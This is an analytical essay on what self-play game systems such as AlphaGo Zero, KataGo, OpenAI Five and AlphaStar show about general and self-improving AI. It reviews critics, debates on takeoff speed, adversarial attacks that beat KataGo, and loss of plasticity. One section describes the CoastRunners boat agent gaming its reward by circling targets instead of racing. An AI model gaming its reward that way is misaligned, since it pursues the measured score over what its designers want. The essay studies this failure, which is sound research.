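DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in representations of information, *k* for built-in knowledge, and *e* for experience. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be very small, so nearly everything would come from *e*. In AlphaGo Zero, *a* included tree search, which programmers had supplied. The board layout and the rules belonged to *r*, and the method for exploiting the board's symmetries combined *a* and *k*. The network also used convolution, a design that lets it recognise the same pattern of stones anywhere on the board.

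Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had learned from screen images and the score, with no rules and no tree search. The Atari system was closer to a blank slate, and Marcus thought it plausible that it could not have mastered Go. If so, AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to extra structure such as the rules and tree search. The inference is reasonable, but Marcus had no experiment to support it, only a suspicion that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go, failed, and not reported it.

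He also argued that success on Go, chess and shogi supports conclusions only about similar games: two-player, zero-sum, with discrete moves and no chance or hidden information. The less a task resembles these games, the weaker the evidence. Diplomacy, for example, is a board game of alliances and betrayals in which players must understand one another's intentions. Even within Go, a person can try a larger board, play to lose, or say whether there are more black stones than white. AlphaGo Zero could not say which color had more stones, and it might need retraining from scratch to play on a larger board or to lose on purpose.

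Some of the built-in structure turned out to matter less than Marcus suggested. AlphaZero learned Go without using the board's symmetries and still beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero. Marcus had also expected that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either existing system had. Less than two years later, MuZero handled both, and its search didn't use the rules to look ahead. But it kept the tree search and needed a new component, the learned model, so the prediction was only partly wrong. MuZero also trained separately on each game, so its results don't address Marcus's objection about transfer. Marcus acknowledged that nobody had searched systematically for built-in structure that would help across many kinds of task.

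### Chollet: skill that practice can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, questioned whether skill at a game is evidence of intelligence. When a person plays chess well, we can reasonably infer that the person is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess. The player must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill differently. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill as they like without making it better at learning. Chollet attributed the intelligence to the people who designed the chess program, and treated the program as a product of it.

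He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks. The measure accounts for how much each task demands beyond what the system has already encountered, what the system knew at the start, and how much experience it used. By this measure, two systems with equal skill at Go can differ greatly in intelligence.

AlphaGo Zero does poorly by this measure. Someone who played ten games of Go every day for 50 years would play about 180,000. The program's three-day run used 27 times as many games, and its 40-day run about 160 times as many. Yudkowsky's comparison favored AlphaGo Zero because he measured in days. The program learned far faster than humanity per day, but far more slowly than a talented child per game. The daily rate matters most when a program can practice in a fast simulator, and the rate per game matters most when each attempt takes real time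 or can break something.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue responding to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to it. A practical objection is that inefficient learners can still be very capable, and someone deciding whether to trust or fear an AI system needs to know what it can do, however much practice it needed. Chollet's argument undermines the step from skill at Go to general learning ability, but it leaves open whether enough practice on enough tasks would produce a useful or dangerous system.

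### Silver and Sutton: reward and experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, drew a much more ambitious conclusion. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise the reward of an agent acting in its environment. In one of their examples, a squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, and deceive other squirrels about their location. Perception, memory and social intelligence all follow from this one goal, provided that the environment is complicated enough to require them.

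"Reward is Enough" treats Go as a small-scale precedent for its claim that maximizing reward could produce general intelligence. Researchers used to work on openings, tactics and endgames separately, with a different method for each, and then had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together from a single reward for winning. In chess, the same algorithm learned other skills, such as keeping the king safe. On this view, we should expect game-playing systems to be narrow, because winning at Go takes only Go skills, but earning reward in a world as rich as ours might take everything we call general intelligence.

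"Reward is Enough" makes two claims. The first is close to true by definition: any behaviour that earns the most reward in a rich environment must include the abilities that environment demands. The second is a conjecture that agents learning by trial and error would find such behaviour in practice. Silver and his co-authors, who include Richard Sutton, offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and accept that learning will fail in some environments. MuZero scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, which suggests that a correct reward may not be enough even in a video game.

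Critics attacked both claims. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis so vague that it was almost meaningless, and complained that its supporters mostly repeat that known solutions are consistent with it. After the fact, an observer can describe almost any successful behaviour as maximising some reward. The original paper partly addresses this problem by excluding rewards designed to produce one particular ability. It predicts that many different simple rewards would each lead to broad abilities. Researchers could test this prediction, but only with an agent in an environment far richer than a game.

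*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) denied that reward maximisation explains knowledge, language or social intelligence. Glukhov traced the idea to radical behaviourism and to the economic view of people as pure maximisers of gain. Other researchers object to reducing reward to a single number, because people and animals pursue several goals that may conflict. They add that an agent built to maximise one number could behave dangerously even if the method worked. Silver and colleagues had argued that a single number can represent a weighted combination of goals. That is mathematically correct, but someone still has to choose the weights, and they may not discover a poor choice until the agent has acted on it.

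### The ceiling on human data

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) turned the hypothesis into a programme for AI research. It describes an era of simulation, which produced the game-playing systems, followed by an era of human data, which produced language models, and a coming era of experience. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, the era of experience began in 2024 with DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof.

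"Welcome to the Era of Experience" mainly argues that human data limits what AI can learn. One reason is that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model. Another is that existing data can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. A system trained only on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events by appeal to gods. People got past such explanations by testing ideas against the world.

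Human ratings still limit what an agent can learn, because a rater who judges an action before seeing its results will mark down a good idea they don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton want rewards that measure consequences instead. For example, people could eat a cake and report how it tasted, rather than having an expert judge the recipe by reading it. For a vaguer goal such as "improve my fitness", a neural network would combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and would adjust over time based on the user's satisfaction. The agent would keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation.

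The results in Go support part of this argument. DeepMind's network for predicting human moves fell behind the self-taught one within a day, so imitation alone appears to limit performance. But AlphaGo Master started from human games, and self-play still took it past human level. AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's own leading example, also learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people before generating 100 million more. The evidence supports adding experience to human data more strongly than it supports doing without human data.

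Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world, whereas training on human data gave language models their breadth. Real-world measurements are plentiful, but most are imperfect stand-ins for what people want. A tutor that maximises exam results might teach little beyond exam technique, which is the problem Schaul identified with proxy rewards. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct many such errors, but do not guarantee it. They also observe that physical experience takes time, which may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Both are among the strongest believers in learning from experience, yet they share the reservation that Yudkowsky had expected from his opponents.

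### The big-world argument

Sutton rejects the idea that, if experience is what matters, a good enough simulator could provide it more easily than the world does. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he and his former student Khurram Javed defend the "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator.

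An agent in such a world can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing. *Reward is enough* gives the example of an early human, who had to know about polar bears and building with ice if born in the Arctic, or about lions and building with mud if born in Africa. No agent can store all the knowledge that every possible life might require, so it has to learn what its own life requires and keep learning as circumstances change.

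A simulator of the real world is an approximation. An agent that practises only in the simulator adapts to its simplifications and can't learn what the simulator leaves out, however much it practises. Sutton and Javed likewise call synthetic data (training data generated by programs) "a big mistake". This argument doesn't apply to Go, because a simulator that follows the rules of Go reproduces the whole game.

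The big-world argument is convincing against relying on a simulator alone, but weaker against using one at all. A simulator, like MuZero's learned model, needs to be accurate only about what affects the task, and an agent can correct the remaining errors later in the real world. The argument also applies to systems that stop learning when training ends, as language models generally do. Sutton estimates that these models represent about a quarter of intelligence, though it's hard to see how anyone could check that figure.

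### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue this programme. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company as an "anti-LLM" developer (LLM stands for large language model) that wants to build "superlearners". Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest ever seed round, at a valuation of $5 billion. It later hired three researchers who had worked with Silver on DeepMind's StarCraft system.

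The money is evidence that investors trust Silver, but not much evidence about whether the method works. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had "grand ambitions and no product". The September news from Kahn covered hiring and funding but included no research results.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Their goal, which they have not yet reached, is a system with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Neural networks tend to lose old skills while learning new ones, and can gradually lose the ability to learn at all. The founders told Sequoia Capital that the loss of old skills is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an existing algorithm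 they call continual backprop.

Neither company has publicly shown an agent that starts without human data, learns in a complex environment, and then picks up unfamiliar tasks faster than a beginner. Such an agent would be the most direct evidence for their programme, and much more informative than another superhuman game player.

### What language models settled

Hanson's test called for AI systems that were both strong and broad, and language models came to fit that description. The same kind of network, trained first to predict text, can translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine without developers having to build a separate component for each. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth on architecture, because breadth required far fewer hand-built parts than Hanson had expected. Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks much too long.

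But language models became broad by absorbing human knowledge, whereas the program that impressed Yudkowsky did without it. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (ishankhire, 2026) summarises an interview in which Karpathy discussed early agents that learned to operate a computer from scratch. They did not know what a button was, or that clicking "Search" on a travel site would find flights. Newer agents start from a model trained on text and images, imitate recordings of people doing tasks, and then learn by trial and error. Random moves in Go eventually produce a winner, which gives a program something to learn from, but random clicks almost never book a flight, so an agent that starts from scratch has few successes to learn from.

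The result of Hanson's test depends on whether we look for complexity in a language model's code or in the trained network. The code that defines and trains the model is short compared with most large software, but the trained network contains billions of numbers that encode an enormous variety of facts and skills, most of which people originally worked out. Hanson was right that broad competence takes a great deal of detailed content, but wrong to expect that engineers would have to assemble it piece by piece, since a network could learn it from text through one general training method.

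This evidence doesn't settle whether one system could outgrow everyone else. Several companies have built broad models by similar methods, which looks more like the competitive economy Hanson described than like foom. But AI systems now measurably speed up AI research, so the feedback most important to Yudkowsky's original argument is only beginning to be properly tested.

### How sudden was AlphaGo?

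Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo in 2021, in a written debate with Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected AI to advance quickly but without sudden jumps. Yudkowsky observed that deep learning had progressed faster and become general earlier than even he had argued in the debate with Hanson. He now distinguished more carefully between two claims. The first was that a sufficiently capable system could improve itself all the way to superintelligence. The second, the only one AlphaGo provides evidence for, was that abilities might rise steeply well before that point just because developers used more computing power or trained for longer.

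Christiano tried to measure how far AlphaGo had departed from the earlier trend, in which Go programs improved by roughly 200 Elo points a year. By his reading of DeepMind's figures, the final self-taught version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo 11 years ahead of the trend. Faster hardware during matches accounted for at least two of those years, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate differences between top programs. Over the discussion, Christiano's estimate rose from about six years ahead to a best guess of about ten.

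Christiano thought the first AlphaGo was much less surprising. It was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier (a stone is a unit of handicap), and the trend had been about one stone a year. Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, however, quotes the president of the British Go Association, who at the time called the program's first win over a professional a "large, sudden jump in strength". Yudkowsky suspected that measuring in stones made the progress look smoother in hindsight. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014.

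Christiano thought the jump happened because few people had invested much in computer Go, so a large, well-funded team could find big improvements that others had missed. He argued that such opportunities become rare as a technology becomes more valuable and more people work on it. Yudkowsky thought general AI might be more like the Wright brothers' aeroplane or the atomic bomb, a single invention whose effects don't follow from the trend of an existing industry. Christiano asked for a near-term prediction that would distinguish their views, and complained that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have one.

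Christiano conceded that if AI systems improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at games, it would happen "extremely fast". He doubted this because so much effort was already going into AI, which should leave fewer easy gains for a newcomer to find. That effort has grown enormously since 2021, so by his argument a jump like the one in Go is now less likely. But the argument is weaker if AI systems can find improvements that human researchers would miss no matter how many were looking.

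## How self-taught players fail

Most arguments about AlphaGo Zero start from its results in ordinary games of Go. Other researchers have looked for conditions in which self-taught programs do badly. Some failures concern reliability, since a program can be far better than any human on average and still lose in situations it rarely met in training. Other failures bear more directly on open-ended self-improvement, because learning slows or stops, or the program keeps getting better at something nobody wanted.

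### Weak players that beat KataGo

KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, learns by self-play, much like AlphaZero. By 2022 its network had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), and it was the strongest publicly available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

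The adversary started from random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so the researchers started with early versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

The researchers' first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers easily fixed this by barring KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and that adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

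The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. For most of the game KataGo's network predicted a win with over 99% confidence, and often the prediction collapsed only one move before the capture. The same attack worked on KataGo without the patch, and extra search did not prevent it:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
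|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move, even on high-end home hardware.

The adversary is a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, a cycle that Elo ratings cannot represent. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an enormous advantage. Other players have since beaten several more leading Go programs in the same way.

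### Why self-play can miss a weakness

In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program plays a limited number of games and relies on a network's estimates. Suppose the network wrongly rates a ring as safe. In self-play the same network chooses moves for both sides, so it gives a low probability to the moves that would capture the ring, and the search rarely tries them. The ring survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the mistaken estimate. Random noise occasionally makes the search try an unlikely move, but capturing a large group takes many moves. This is a failure of coverage, in Schaul's sense, because the training games don't include a proper attack on a ring.

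Wu suggested instead that the cause is KataGo's use of convolution, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. The network may therefore have learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large rings.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. Within months the original adversary could no longer win, losing all 50 games in one test. But after further training against the retrained program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing a ring.

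In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others by training new adversaries against each. Wu had kept adding ring positions to KataGo's training, but one adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations, using a bigger, more oblong ring. Another beat the December 2023 version without any ring, by inducing KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped it from recapturing. This adversary was trained with 6% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 simulations, but did less well against deeper search.

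The researchers next tried to repair KataGo by alternately training it and an adversary for nine rounds. The final KataGo won almost every game against almost all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much compute, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The last adversary of the series, which had more training, won 42% even at 65,536 simulations.

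To test Wu's explanation, Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games against a version of the ring adversary. This result rules out convolution as the cause and leaves self-play as a likely one, though a deeper transformer or another design might still avoid the problem.

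These repairs did increase the compute needed for attacks, and defending against any single known attack took little compute. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a way to generate varied attacks with less compute might eventually close the gaps. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent errs, without training an adversary each time.

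People have blind spots too. Professionals had used KataGo for years as a practice partner and analysis tool, with no record of any of them exploiting its weakness with ring-shaped groups. But a novice can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation, whereas KataGo was trained on many examples and still failed on slight variations.

KataGo's weakness is mainly a problem of reliability, since the program became superhuman in ordinary play despite it. It matters for self-improvement only because a system that measures its progress by playing against itself will not detect a weakness that all its versions share.

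### Small changes to familiar games

Atari programs practise on a single game whose layout hardly varies, so they can score well with habits that fit only that layout. *Schema Networks* (Kansky et al., 2017) tested this with Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. The researchers trained agents with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method at the time, and then changed the game without allowing further practice. With the paddle a few pixels higher, A3C averaged 0.6 points, or 11.1 if its input also labelled the objects on the screen. The researchers' own system, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and uses them to plan, averaged 41.4.

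That comparison is weaker than it looks. The paper gives no score for A3C on the original game, so we can't tell how far its score fell, and A3C had only 200,000 frames of practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Its agents had practised for 200 million frames per game, and most of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one change stopped all the cars. In Pong, one change made the opponent's paddle stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent.

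About 130 people also took part, each practising one game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing the original and a changed version. Of the 15 games, people scored higher on the changed version in 13 and lower in two. The agents scored lower on most of the changed versions. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard methods, lost more than half its score on 10 of them. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can use that paddle to judge the ball's height. An agent that does this misses the ball when the paddle stops moving.

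One of the two games in which people did worse was Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, though the agents' scores fell further. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the people were tired or had learned safe routes that no longer worked. Relying on old routes would be the same mistake the agents made. People also already know about cars and roads before they play these games, so the comparison doesn't show that they would learn better than the agents from nothing.

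Sometimes an agent keeps a skill but cannot recognise when to use it. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), researchers added visual clutter such as green lines to Breakout, then trained a separate network to make the new screens look like the old ones. The original agent scored highly again when given the converted images.

### How many levels an agent needs

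If agents fail because they have practised on too few situations, more varied practice should help. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set and test it on levels it has never seen. Every agent had the same amount of practice, and the table gives the percentage of levels solved:

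| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every training level but failed a third of the new ones. This gap almost disappeared with 16,000 training levels, and the deeper network needed far fewer levels to do well. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training also helped.

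*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, much as they do in Atari games. Agents got through the first several levels of most games and appeared to be making progress, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

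These results support the reply that variety and better networks can fix much of the problem. But people supplied the variety by writing a generator for each game and choosing what could differ between levels. A new CoinRun level still has the same goal and the same kinds of obstacle, so success on it is evidence of reliability within one game, not of transfer to different games. Other researchers have since pursued such transfer by training agents on large numbers of games.

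### Losing the ability to learn

To improve indefinitely, a system must also keep its ability to learn from new data, which is called plasticity. Losing plasticity is different from forgetting, because a network can remember its old tasks perfectly and still be unable to learn a new one.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network keeps its ability to learn by giving it a long series of similar tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell two new categories of image apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 600 pictures of each and was then tested on 100 others. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy dropped from 89% on an early task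 to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about as well as a linear network, one with no intermediate layers, does.

Reinforcement learning produced a more serious failure. Dohare and colleagues used PPO, a widely used learning method, to train a simulated four-legged "ant" robot to walk forwards. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, PPO adapted worse after each change. Even when the friction stayed the same, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt. A reinforcement learner's data change as its behaviour changes, even in an unchanging world, and the same is true of self-play.

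Inside the failing networks, many units (the network's simple processing elements) had become almost inactive, others had become similar to one another, and the weights had grown. A network starts with small random weights, which give it a variety of units to build on, and ordinary training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation, the researchers' remedy, keeps restoring it. After each training step, the algorithm updates a usefulness score u for every unit:

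u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights w. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or if later units barely use it. Every so often, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. The new unit's score also starts at zero, so the algorithm doesn't replace it until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 steps.

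With continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. A penalty on large weights alone also preserved plasticity in many tests. DeepMind included such a penalty in AlphaGo Zero's loss for a different reason, but it may have helped the program keep learning for 40 days. Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, expects these ideas to solve forgetting as well. The experiments provide less evidence for that, because in the test where the network had to learn more and more image categories, it kept training on the old ones.

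The image and robot experiments used small networks of older designs, so modern language models might have escaped the problem. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle they took a copy of the model, trained it on Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned. Practice in other languages at first helped the larger models to learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The effect was fairly small, and it began later in larger models:

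T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies the amount of training before the decline by about 1.8. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller models, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point to separate work in which billion-parameter models became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens of training.

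Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so the loss can occur without sudden changes of task. The cause is still unclear. Inactive units, large weights and abnormal attention patterns (attention is how these models relate one word to another) all appeared in some models, but none consistently tracked the decline. Training included a common penalty on large weights, but this did not prevent the decline. The study did not test continual backpropagation, so we don't yet know whether this remedy works for language models.

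Of the failures discussed here, loss of plasticity is the most direct obstacle to a single network improving forever. It is a weaker obstacle to a series of systems, because developers can train a new network from scratch and give it the data the old one collected. They do this routinely, but for a large language model it can cost millions of dollars each time.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

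A program can also keep learning successfully and still fail if its score doesn't match what its designers want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but they used the game's own score as the reward, which gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course.

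The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. The agent had learned well by the only measure it had, its score, but human players also knew that they were in a race.

As DeepMind (2020) explains, giving an agent extra rewards along the way can make a task easier to learn, but can also change which behaviour earns the most. One way to avoid this is to calculate the bonus for each move from a measure of progress Φ:

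bonus = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

If Φ is the distance along the course, moving 10 metres forwards earns 10 points and moving 10 metres back loses them, so circling earns nothing. This works for a race because distance measures progress well. It's much harder to write down such a measure for a goal like doing good research.

This failure matters for self-improvement because more training doesn't correct it. A better learner would find the lagoon sooner and circle it more efficiently, and its rising score would look like progress.

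OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, asking people to rate its behaviour, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. The first two bring back the human guidance that self-taught systems do without. Training on many games may avoid that, but the agent could learn the wrong lesson. If driving off the road carried only a small penalty in every racing game it had practised, it might treat leaving the road as minor even where doing so would cause much more harm.

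## StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

Go, chess and shogi have two players, who both see the whole board. From about 2018, researchers applied self-play to games that last longer, hide part of the position or involve several players. To make it work, they usually had to add better algorithms, more computing power or the human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had done without.

### Why self-play suits two-player zero-sum games

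In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that practises only against itself can in principle learn to hold its own against anyone. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average result when that player uses strategy x and the opponent uses strategy y. A pair of strategies (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone:

u(x, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y) for every x and y

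The second inequality holds because the opponent's gain is the first player's loss. If some y gave the first player less than u(x\*, y\*), the opponent would gain by switching to it, and the pair would not be an equilibrium. So x\* guarantees at least u(x\*, y\*) on average against every opponent, including opponents the program never met in training. In a balanced game that amount is 0, so x\* cannot lose on average. If self-play reaches a point where neither copy can improve against the other, it has found such a strategy.

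In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time. On average, this wins a third of the games, loses a third and draws a third against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. An equilibrium strategy protects a player from losing on average, but it does not exploit an opponent's mistakes.

### Going in circles

This argument does not guarantee that self-play will reach the equilibrium. Suppose the first version of a learner always plays rock, and each new version learns the best reply to the last one. The second version plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, yet the learner is back where it began. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls this "chasing its tail".

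One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which each new version trains against a mixture of all the earlier ones. If the first version plays rock and the second plays paper, the third trains against an even mix of the two. Paper earns +½ on average against that mix, scissors 0 and rock −½, so the third version also plays paper. Once the history contains one rock and three papers, scissors becomes the best reply. The shares of the three moves gradually approach a third each. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of versions converges to an equilibrium even though the latest version keeps changing.

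Hidden information makes such mixtures necessary. A good move in Go is good whatever the player would have done in other positions, but in poker the value of a large bet depends on how often the player would also make it with a weak hand, because the opponent takes that into account. A player has to get these proportions right, and changing one changes the value of the others. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary learning can therefore cycle, diverge or become chaotic.

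### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 decisions per game. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team and received nearly the same information, so the game was in effect a contest between two players.

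OpenAI Five was trained with PPO, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the network predicted. Unlike AlphaZero, it did not search ahead. In 80% of practice games the current version played itself, and in the rest it played older versions, which guards against cycling. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and processed about a million frames a second. Even if each frame covered only a thirtieth of a second of play, that comes to more than 16,000 years of Dota.

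The program did not learn from human games, but the developers used their knowledge of Dota in other ways. Their reward counted winning and also events such as collecting resources and heroes dying, and they report that these extra signals were important for successful training. They subtracted the other team's reward to keep the game zero-sum. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and gained abilities. The developers also limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes and removed items that let a player control several units at once.

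In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but without those its win rate was still about 99%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

The developers changed the game version, the inputs or the network about every two weeks, and transferred the existing skills to the new network each time. Afterwards they trained a fresh network on the final set-up, which used about 20% of the computing power and won over 98% of its games against the original. The original had levelled off at a lower skill, which fits the evidence on loss of plasticity, although this comparison can't establish the cause. The fresh network needed less computing power partly because people had already spent ten months finding out what to train.

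### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player runs an economy and commands an army, with much of the map hidden. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that their program, AlphaStar, had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. New strategies were also hard to discover. A player who has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first after switching to aircraft, and random exploration almost never produces the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. The learner would therefore give up on aircraft before discovering what they can do.

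DeepMind dealt with this by starting from human play. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) reports that the data consisted of 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. A network trained to imitate them was already better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then improved it, but human data still guided the training. The training process penalized the program when its choices diverged from the imitation network's, and in some games rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player put up buildings.

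In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues removed these kinds of help. They used an Elo scale on which a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's "elite" built-in opponent scores 603:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

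AlphaStar got most of the benefit of reinforcement learning only when human games kept guiding what it tried. This counts against treating it as a self-taught system that merely had a head start.

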